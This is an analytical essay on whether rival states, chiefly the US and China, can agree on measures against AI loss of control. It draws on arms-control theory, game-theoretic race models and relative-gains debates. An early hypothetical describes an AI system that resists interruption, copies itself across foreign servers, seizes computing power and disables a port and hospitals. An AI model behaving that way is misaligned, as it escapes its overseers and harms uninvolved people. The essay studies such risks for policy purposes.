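# Shared misalignment risk and AI agreements between hostile states

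## The question and the background it needs

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, a definition George Perkovich still uses in *No Losers*. Many people who study arms control believe that such cooperation achieves little until the states have eased their political quarrel. Artificial intelligence may be an exception. An advanced AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, as ozone loss or a pandemic does, so even two governments that detest each other would both have reason to prevent it. It is unclear whether that shared reason can produce agreements, and of what kind. The answer matters most for the United States and China, which have talked about AI risks on and off since 2023 while competing to build the most capable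 systems.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their aims directly. What a system learns to pursue may differ from what its developers meant.

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrow definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also covers milder cases, since it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify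 or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference also matters for diplomacy, because a warning from abroad is most useful while someone can still regain control.

Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. A developer may notice a misaligned system and switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without an AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

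A hypothetical case shows how the harm could cross a border. A company in one country trains an AI system to find and repair software flaws. Because the system scored better in training when nothing interrupted it, it learned to keep itself running. It copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and breaks into other machines for more computing power. It also breaks software used by a port and a hospital network in a rival country, and both shut down. The rival's government did nothing to cause this, cannot switch off the original system, and may well mistake the damage for an attack.

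A common danger here means a harm that would affect rival states alike, whichever of them caused it. The port and the hospitals are a small example. Expert opinion varies greatly on whether anything of the kind would happen on a catastrophic scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The case that politics comes first

Rapprochement is a lasting easing of political hostility between rival states. The best-known argument that arms control has to wait for it comes from Colin Gray, a British-born strategist whose work influenced US nuclear policy from the 1970s on. In *House of Cards*, Gray (1992) argued that the more reason states have to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. He called this the arms control paradox and concluded, in words adapted from George Will, that agreements are either impossible or unimportant.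 States arm because they are in political conflict, and the same conflict that creates the need for limits gives each side reasons to keep the weapons a useful treaty would take away. Once the conflict fades, both sides will sign, but by then the limits hardly matter.

Gray drew on the naval and disarmament conferences of the 1920s and 1930s and on the US-Soviet talks about strategic nuclear arms. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, also cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who concluded that the political relationship had affected the success or failure of arms control much more than arms control had affected the relationship.

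Dodge (2026) points out in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that Soviet strategic nuclear weapons increased about fourfold between 1972, the year of the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and 1985. She credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the change in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev. Much of her evidence, though, bears on a related claim, that negotiating does not by itself turn enemies into friends. That claim is compatible with the view that enemies can sign useful agreements and remain enemies.

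*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) makes the same case against present-day negotiation. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to replace it. Their military build-ups serve that aim, so neither will bargain its build-up away. In his view, the United States does not need an arms treaty with Britain or France and cannot get a worthwhile one from Russia or China. His one concession is to favour regular communication with both rivals, provided it does not become a negotiation.

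Payne, Dodge and Trachtenberg all build on Gray and write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation. Rumer's *A Farewell to Arms . . . Control* (2018), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is more useful on this point. He regards arms control as a critical tool, yet he finds that its history closely follows the political relationship between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the first strategic arms talks. Limits on missiles and missile defences came in 1972, with President Nixon's overture to Moscow. President Carter withdrew the second SALT treaty from consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The New START treaty of 2010 came out of President Obama's "reset" with Russia.

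Rumer's chronology is more mixed than his summary of it. The hotline of 1963 followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war. Both kept to the limits of the unratified second SALT treaty for most of the 1980s, even though relations were bad. By Rumer's own account, worsening relations brought them back to negotiations in 1985, although the talks made real progress only after Gorbachev's rise. Perkovich reads the same history as showing that better relations make restraint easier to negotiate and that negotiating restraint can improve relations. He accepts that limits are hardest to get when states most need them.

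Gray's word "unimportant" is also somewhat vague. If a critic can apply it to any treaty that hostile states sign, no case could count against the paradox. The paradox is testable only if someone specifies beforehand how much an agreement must demand of its parties to count as significant.

### The argument from a common danger

The opposing tradition is about as old as nuclear strategy. Its central claim is that hostile states almost always have important interests in common, even in military policy. Robert Jervis calls this the fundamental postulate of arms control in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Both sides can lose a war, in the sense that each would have preferred some other outcome to fighting, even if perhaps only one can win it. Hostile states showed some restraint even in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany, for instance, did not use poison gas against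 each other's forces.

Jervis had in mind a war between the two states themselves. An AI system beyond anyone's control is a different kind of danger, because neither state would choose to unleash it on the other. That seems to make the case for cooperation stronger for AI than for missiles. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. A loss of control over an advanced AI system would harm all states, whichever of them had built it.
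2. Each state wants to avoid that harm for its own sake, whatever it thinks of its rivals.
3. States will agree to a measure if each expects to be better off with it than without it.
4. A measure that reduces the danger leaves each state better off.
5. Rival states can therefore agree on such measures without any prior easing of hostility.

A follower of Gray could accept that the harm would strike everyone and that everyone wants to avoid it. The argument also depends on the claim that a measure which reduces the danger leaves each state better off. No government wants a runaway system, but governments do want to train powerful models, partly for use against one another, and a runaway system would come from that training. A ban on such training would make them give up something they want, while a promise to telephone after an accident would make them give up almost nothing. So the argument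 may succeed for some measures and fail for others.

It also depends on what governments believe. A government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy has no motive to help prevent it, however real the danger is. Jervis also gives a reason for caution about shared interests in general. He concedes that the great successes of arms control under Gorbachev came less from intellectual ingenuity than from change inside the Soviet Union.

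### Hostility, distrust and lack of verification

"Bad relations" between states can mean at least three things, which call for different remedies. The first is hostility, where a state wants its rival to end up weaker or wants something the rival is determined to keep. The second is distrust, where a state expects its rival to break its word. The third is a lack of verification, where a state has no adequate way to check that its rival is keeping an agreement.

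Opposed aims and expected cheating are separate obstacles to arms control, but they are easy to conflate, as Trachtenberg's case shows. He attributes the failure of arms control to the parties' opposed aims, then to Moscow's record of cheating, and he quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that nations are armed because they mistrust each other. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, decisions to agree and to comply depend on what each party believes about the other's willingness to do the same. Two states could therefore want the same outcome and still fail to reach it because each expected the other to cheat.

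Verification can fail for reasons that have little to do with politics. Perkovich notes that remote sensors can rarely show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that states cannot verifiably limit the cyber capabilities that threaten command systems. Friendlier relations would not solve these technical problems, though the states might worry less about them.

A common danger gives hostile states a reason to want the same thing, but it does not give them grounds to believe each other or a way to check. So when an agreement between enemies fails, the failure supports Gray only if hostility caused it.

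The claim that hostile states can reach agreements without rapprochement is separate from the claim that a common danger is enough to produce them, and the first could be true while the second is false. This distinction affects how to read nearly all the evidence. A single serious treaty between enemies would show that rapprochement is not necessary, but something other than a shared danger might have produced the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often negotiate for competitive advantage, as the United States and Britain did between the world wars when they held Japan to a ratio of six to their ten in naval strength.

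Washington and Moscow faced the danger of nuclear war throughout the 1960s. By Rumer's dates, they had a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but they capped their missiles only after about ten years and a thaw in relations. So the danger was enough to produce a hotline but apparently not enough, on its own, to produce limits on arsenals. It is harder to say whether the thaw was necessary, because satellites that could count missile silos also arrived in those years.

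### A scale of agreements

The hotline and the missile cap required very different things of the two governments. Sibylle Bauer, writing on conventional weapons after the Cold War, similarly distinguishes restrictions on arms from the "softer elements" of arms control, such as transparency and the exchange of information. For AI, five steps cover most of the range of possible agreements.

| Step | What each state does | What it costs |
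|---|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | Explains how it sees the danger | Officials' time, and perhaps criticism at home |
| 2. Incident notification | Warns the other when a system causes serious harm or slips out of control | An admission of failure, and a hint of what its systems can do |
| 3. Exchange of testing methods | Shares ways to find out whether a system deceives its operators or resists shutdown | Knowledge that may help the rival build better systems |
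| 4. Rule on one use | Renounces a single application, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | One military option, often with only the rival's word in return |
| 5. Verified restraint agreement | Limits what it develops, trains or deploys, and lets others check | Potential power, and some secrecy about its laboratories and computing centres |

The lower steps are confidence-building measures, which make rivals' conduct more visible or predictable without limiting their forces. A restraint agreement limits what a state may develop, train or deploy. A rule on one use is a narrow restraint agreement, usually without much verification. The order is rough, because a government might find it easier to renounce a use it never wanted than to show a rival how it tests its best models.

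Trachtenberg has no objection to the lowest step, and Gray's paradox concerns significant limits, so the two sides disagree mainly about the highest steps. Perkovich expects future arms control in general to focus on conduct and its effects, because computer code and other multipurpose technologies are so hard to count or inspect. That would favour rules on particular uses. Some of the rules he has in mind would be impossible to verify, and he sees their value in public debate and in the political damage of appearing unlikely to keep them.

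### Six questions for comparing dangers

Ozone loss, smallpox, COVID-19 and nuclear weapons are all precedents for AI, but they support different conclusions about whether hostile states can reach agreement. Each is more informative the more it resembles AI in the ways that make agreement easy or hard.

1. Does the activity that causes the danger add to state power? Aerosol sprays did not, and ballistic missiles do. Where it does, a state that stops loses ground to any rival that carries on, and Gray's paradox has its full force.
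2. Does the harm strike all states? A government that expects to escape lightly, or believes that only its rival's systems will fail, has less reason to pay for prevention.
3. Does a state's safety depend on its rival's conduct? If a country can protect itself alone, by vaccinating its people or hardening its software, it can do without the rival's signature. If it cannot, the rival has something to bargain with.
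4. Can each side see cheating without exposing its secrets? Inspectors who confirmed that a training run stayed within an agreed limit might also learn how the rival builds its models.
5. Have governments measured the danger, and do they accept the measurement? For loss of control the answer so far is no. Experts disagree about its likelihood and its severity, and even the definitions differ.
6. Is there a cheap substitute? A substitute lets a state give up the dangerous activity and keep most of what it wanted from it. For AI that would mean a way to build systems as useful as the present ones, at a similar price, that people could reliably correct and stop.

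## Formal models of a race that could end in disaster for all

Whether a state gains by holding back its AI programme depends on what its rival does, and neither can be sure what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A modeller lists each player's options, assigns a number to how much each player values each possible outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. The conclusions depend on the numbers the modeller assumes.

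### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this view and then argues against it. Supporters think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, may arrive soon. They also think that the first state to control it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. On a rough scale, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead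 of 0), so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model a disaster that would ruin both states by lowering the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would still rather race alone than join in restraint, and each still fears being the only one to hold back. The game changes only if racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint. A runaway system can have that effect, because it would endanger the state that built it even if nobody else was racing.

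Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They argue that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. To give a decisive advantage, the system's abilities would have to grow very fast, before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that do not depend on misalignment. A rival that saw the project nearing success might attack it, and a successful project would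 put enormous power in the hands of a few people at home. The right-hand column below shows their payoffs.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

(Their printed table lists the column player's payoff first, against the usual convention. Read the usual way, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which is not the game their text describes.)

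In the trust dilemma, a state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If it expects restraint, it gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If it expects racing, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and distrust alone can keep two governments in the second, which is worse for both. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is 10, which is only illustrative. If that payoff were 3 and nothing else changed, the threshold would be one in two.

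Racing remains an equilibrium because the danger is shared. A state that holds back while its rival races gives up its own chance of winning and is still exposed to whatever the rival builds. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese military dominance as no better than a loss of control. If the United States cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead, even though this puts everyone at a 10% risk. By the same reasoning, an agreement would change the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification could provide this kind of assurance, as could conditional commitments,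 in which one state binds itself to hold back if the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take two further steps to reach the trust dilemma. They doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage, because a small lead may not be enough and because rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A state certain of its rival's restraint would now be indifferent, and any doubt would make racing the better choice. They reach the trust dilemma only by also raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease tension. This assumes a lot, since critics of arms control doubt that cooperation between hostile states would work. They could have reached the trust dilemma more directly by subtracting the disaster from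 the lone racer's payoff as well.

Their wider argument that racing is against a state's own interest relies less on the tables than on two claims about the effects of racing. They claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, by persuading it that it has no choice. They also claim that racing wastes much of the safety research meant to make the race survivable, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when the test goes badly. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, and they deny that any government could be certain of this. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still finds that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

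### The point at which each side stops racing

How bad does the disaster have to be before a state prefers to pause? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work this out for a leader and a laggard who each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Their model has five quantities:

- **The lead (Δ)** is zero when the two states are level and grows as one pulls ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
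- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Hostility between the states is one of the things it covers.
- **The cost of disaster (C)** is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can exceed 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ)** governs how far the better-placed state can count on winning.
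- **Safety (s)** is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racer that wins causes a disaster 15% of the time.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Its expected payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

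where s′ is the rival's level of safety. The cost C appears in both halves because the disaster hurts both states, whichever of them won.

Take two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, a combination that Roussel and colleagues also plot. The formula gives each state these payoffs as the disaster gets worse:

| Outcome for one state | C = 0 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
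|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.43 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

All three columns include the same 15% risk. When C is zero, disaster is exactly as bad as defeat, so a state that sees no difference between subjugation and extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman, whose survival-minded states rank the two equally but are said to face a trust dilemma. That result must therefore depend heavily on the other dangers they list, war and the concentration of power at home. Roussel and colleagues get a trust dilemma by allowing disaster to be worse than defeat.

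Each state has two switching points. It will pause alongside a pausing rival once C reaches

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches

(0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

The leader and the laggard switch at different points because q is smaller for the leader. A state that will probably win anyway gains little from cutting corners and would be risking a disaster it could avoid. A state that will probably lose has much more to gain. With W and σ as before, the switching points are:

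| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader pauses if laggard does | Laggard pauses if leader does | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | at any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Four situations can result. In the middle row, if the cost of disaster is 2, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If the cost is 3.5, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, which is the trust dilemma. If the cost is 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony.

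The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when the lead is bigger. In the bottom row, at a cost of 2, the shared danger makes the leader pause whatever the laggard does, which lets the laggard race to overtake it. Verification alone would not solve this, because the laggard prefers racing alone to a joint pause. An agreement would have to offer the laggard something more, such as a share of the benefits, or threaten it with a penalty.

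The bottom row has no trust dilemma. Below a cost of 1.4 both states race, between 1.4 and 3.6 only the laggard does, and above 3.6 both pause. So the hopeful case, in which two rivals need only reassure each other, applies to rivals that are fairly close.

### A race in which each side can watch the other

The states in that model choose once and then learn the result. Real programmes run for years, and each side can see some of what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh study this situation with two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), and suggest in a footnote that the results might carry over to the United States and China.

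Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero up to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Once it goes beyond that level, disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk at each moment may rise as the firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. In the cautious strategy, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the two firms advance together at the same rate as safety knowledge.

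The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs. Write g for the speed of safety as a share of the maximum, α for the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Among strategies that depend only on the current state of play, Fudenberg and Koh find that:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing for good;
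- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The quantity (1 − g)α is the extra growth in profit a firm gets from running at full speed instead of at the speed of safety, if its rival's speed stays the same. Suppose this is 20% a year, and a rival's progress takes away half as much as a firm's own progress adds. If the rate of disaster is the same at any distance beyond safety, pacing becomes possible once that rate reaches 10% a year, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above 20%. These are enormous risks, so self-interest alone would rule out a race only if the gains from speed were modest or the danger very high.

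In the middle range, a firm facing a rival that always races has no reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the firm slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety until the other catches up. If the other firm then keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profits, against 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader does slightly better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even briefly, because the danger comes from the most advanced system, which is its own.

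The leader also keeps racing forever if capability is already far ahead of safety, even at risk levels where pacing would have been stable had it begun in time. Safety would take too long to catch up, and the existing systems would remain dangerous throughout the pause. An agreement to pace therefore becomes harder to reach the longer both sides delay it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other's newest systems only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the understanding can now build a lead before its rival notices, and keep it. At low risk, pacing fails even without a delay. At high risk, it lasts however long the delay is, so fear can replace verification only in this case. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, so the firms need some way to observe each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh mention outside evaluators working within the companies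 as one possibility.

### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

Safety research can increase the danger in a race, because a developer may respond to a safer system by going faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, concerns a race to deploy a risky technology in which, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, competitors learn more by waiting. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, extra speed can cancel a gain in safety. Suppose that research halves the risk from racing, from 15% to 7.5%. For the evenly matched states above, the cost of disaster needed to make a joint pause stable rises from 1.6 to 2.5. If the actual cost is 2, two states that had been pausing would now race, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 7.5%. For two states already racing, the risk would fall by half.

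Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that faster safety progress favours pacing. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of progress. Some research makes an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster, which makes racing less dangerous and so more attractive, in Fudenberg and Koh's model as well. Other research helps safety knowledge advance faster, so a careful developer can go almost as fast as a reckless one and there is less to gain from recklessness. Rivals who pool their safety research would therefore want to know which kind they were sharing. Even very fast safety progress does not guarantee pacing. If the danger grows in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, however closely safety keeps up.

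### Which results depend on the assumed numbers

The models of Katzke and Futerman, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh differ in almost every detail, but all three contain situations in which racing and restraint are both stable. This follows from the structure of the problem, because a state's own restraint removes only part of a common danger, so what the rival does still matters. The difference between leader and laggard is also structural, at least in a contest where cutting corners improves the chance of winning. Agreement among the authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung co-wrote three of the five papers discussed here. The Roussel paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

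The 15% risk is a weakly supported assumption. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more. Median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5%. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, but the model requires estimates of the extra risk from racing and of the risk that remains when both sides pause. Roussel and colleagues set the second risk at zero.

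In this model, a more dangerous race is easier to avoid by agreement. It is also harder to leave unilaterally, because a racer gains speed in proportion to the risk it accepts. For evenly matched states, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the cost of disaster at which a joint pause becomes stable from 2.9 to 0.6, but raises the cost at which a state would pause alone from 5.2 to 21.3. The second result would reverse if the extra risk brought no extra speed. At 30% risk, with only the speed gained at 15%, a state would pause alone once the cost reached 3.1, compared with 8.9 in the original example, where the risk is 15%.

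Roussel and colleagues also make the joint pause very attractive by assuming that neither side loses anything from the delay and that one of them always ends up building superintelligence safely. This is a more appealing bargain than a moratorium with no known end. In their equations, σ measures how much a lead or cutting corners affects who wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds. Their finding that uncertainty favours a pause therefore applies to races that are hard to predict, not to doubts about the technology.

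Whether stronger rivalry makes restraint harder depends on how a model treats time. In Roussel's model, a bigger prize for the winner makes pausing harder, because a racer can take the prize from a rival that has paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater harm from a rival's progress makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because the firms gain less when both race. This result holds if the rate of disaster is constant and each firm sees the other's moves at once, and the effect weakens as detection gets slower. They also assume that equal progress leaves both firms better off, which may not hold for two governments that care mainly about who is ahead.

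The models show that hostility does not always make restraint irrational. No player in them likes its rival or cares about its welfare, but in some circumstances the players still restrain themselves, even at the top of the scale of agreements, where states limit what they develop. Nobody has measured the size of the prize, the harm a disaster would do or how much weight each government gives to them, so it is unclear whether the United States and China are in such circumstances. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a state is not a single player. An American administration faces an election within four years, which can make short-term advantage matter more than a later danger.

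Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete experience of it. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the true cost of disaster, and leave differing beliefs to future work. But suppose one of two evenly matched states puts the cost at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The switching points in their model suggest that the first will pause and the second will race, regardless of what the other does, even though both face the same danger.

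## Relative gains and the effect of hostility

In most models of an AI race, each player cares about its rival's success only to the extent that it lowers the player's own payoff. A government may also care how much an enemy would gain from an agreement, and may reject a deal that benefits both states because it benefits the enemy more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning a state's gains compared with its rival's.

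### Grieco's objection

Joseph Grieco gave the objection its best-known form in a dispute between liberal institutionalists and realists over international politics. Both schools accepted that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can make them keep their promises. Liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could still help states cooperate. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) gave the more pessimistic realist reply that a partner may later become an enemy, so a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that gives its partner relatively more, even if the arrangement would bring it large gains. It may refuse even if it expects everyone to keep their word.

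Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

- **V** is the state's own payoff.
- **W** is its partner's payoff, so W − V is the gap in the partner's favour.
- **k** is how much the state minds the gap. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, and between enemies it should be larger.
- **U** is the value the state finally puts on the outcome. A gap in the state's own favour makes W − V negative and so raises U.

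Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applies the formula to a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner. If k is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35, which is 0.5, and accepts it. Lieshout considers this a flaw, because Grieco writes that a state will refuse whenever it expects its partner to gain more. But the formula is more useful than a rule that the state always refuses, because it shows how strong the concern must be to block a particular deal. In this example, the state refuses once k exceeds 25/35, or about 0.71.

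### Two states, many states and the use of force

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and examined how this would affect cooperation. He found that the concern impedes cooperation between two states but weakens among many, because two states that refuse a profitable deal for fear of each other both fall behind everyone else. It also matters much less if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma.

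Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma illustrates Snidal's last point. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k and holding back alone is worth −2k. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if k exceeds 4, meaning that a state weights the difference in payoffs more than four times as heavily as its own payoff. Smaller values of k still make restraint harder, because a state will hold back only if it believes the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (1 + 2k)/9. That threshold is 11% when k is 0, 33% when k is 1 and 78% when k is 3.

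Dozens of countries could join a system for reporting AI accidents, but a limit on the most advanced models would mainly bind the United States and China, which is close to Snidal's two-state case. Adding more members might not do much to reduce concern about relative gains. According to a fellowship proposal in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states, and his conclusions fail for public goods among many. The proposal is a summary without a published proof, but the objection is plausible for AI. If a few states reduced the danger by holding back their AI development, every other country would become safer without giving anything up and would gain ground on the states that held back.

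Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the disagreement to differences in the circumstances states face rather than in what they want. Economists similarly explain why a monopoly and a competitive firm behave differently by looking at their markets, since both want profit. The states in Powell's model care only about their own payoffs, but a partner's larger gain today may help it win a war later. They therefore have to worry about the gap if the expected losses from war are low enough to make force worth using, but can accept unequal deals if those losses are too high. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a commentary on Powell's article, concludes that the usual choice between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals.

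On Powell's account, unequal gains from an AI agreement matter mainly if either side could turn what it gains into force. A warning that a system has escaped gives the recipient little it could use in a war. A better method of testing models might give it more, and a limit on training directly affects how powerful each side's systems become. Nuclear weapons already make a war between the United States and China ruinous, which by Powell's reasoning should make both governments less anxious about small gaps. But Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that expects superintelligence to do this has good reason to worry about the gap, but otherwise it could tolerate a fairly unequal bargain.

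### When the loss is survival itself

If a disaster harmed two states equally, the gap between them (W − V in Grieco's formula) would be zero, and each state's utility would fall by the full amount of its loss. Suppose Lieshout's deal, worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, also removed a danger with an expected loss of 100 for each (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The payoffs would rise to 125 and 160. The gap would still be 35, but the first state would now refuse only if k exceeded about 3.6.

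In Lieshout's example, a state may loathe the fact that its ally will gain far more than it does, but will still join the alliance if doing so saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. He thinks Grieco went wrong by ignoring the status quo, since a state has to compare a deal with what it can expect without one.

A loss of control over AI is a less certain threat than the enemy in Lieshout's example, and whether a state would accept an agreement depends heavily on how likely its government thinks the threat is. If the expected loss were 5 instead of 100, the state would refuse once k exceeded 0.86, which is barely higher than the threshold without any danger.

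Realists assume that states try to survive, so they do not believe that states care only about relative gains. A state that did would be indifferent to a catastrophe that hurt both countries equally, and a common danger would give it no reason to cooperate. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, similarly argue that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, but that their interests diverge over the outcomes between the best and the worst, particularly over relative gains and the distribution of power.

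### Agreements that freeze a lead

Some measures that reduce the danger would also keep the leading state ahead. If two states stop training more powerful systems, a state that was catching up loses its chance to draw level, and a leader that was pulling away loses the larger advantage it expected. Each government may expect to gain on the other if training continues. Both would then regard a freeze as a relative loss, although they could not both be right.

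Goodwill after a settlement does not remove the problem of relative gains. The commentary on Powell describes India's acceptance of the status quo with China as a relative loss for India, because China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Relations improved afterwards, but the division stayed the same.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats the choice of terms as a problem that states must solve before they can worry about cheating, since there are always many ways to write a treaty. The prospect of long cooperation helps with enforcement, because states keep a treaty when they value the cooperation it will bring. But it can also make agreement harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if the terms will last. A shared danger makes delay riskier for both sides and so should speed up the bargaining. It may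 also give an advantage to whichever government fears the danger less, because that government is more willing to wait.

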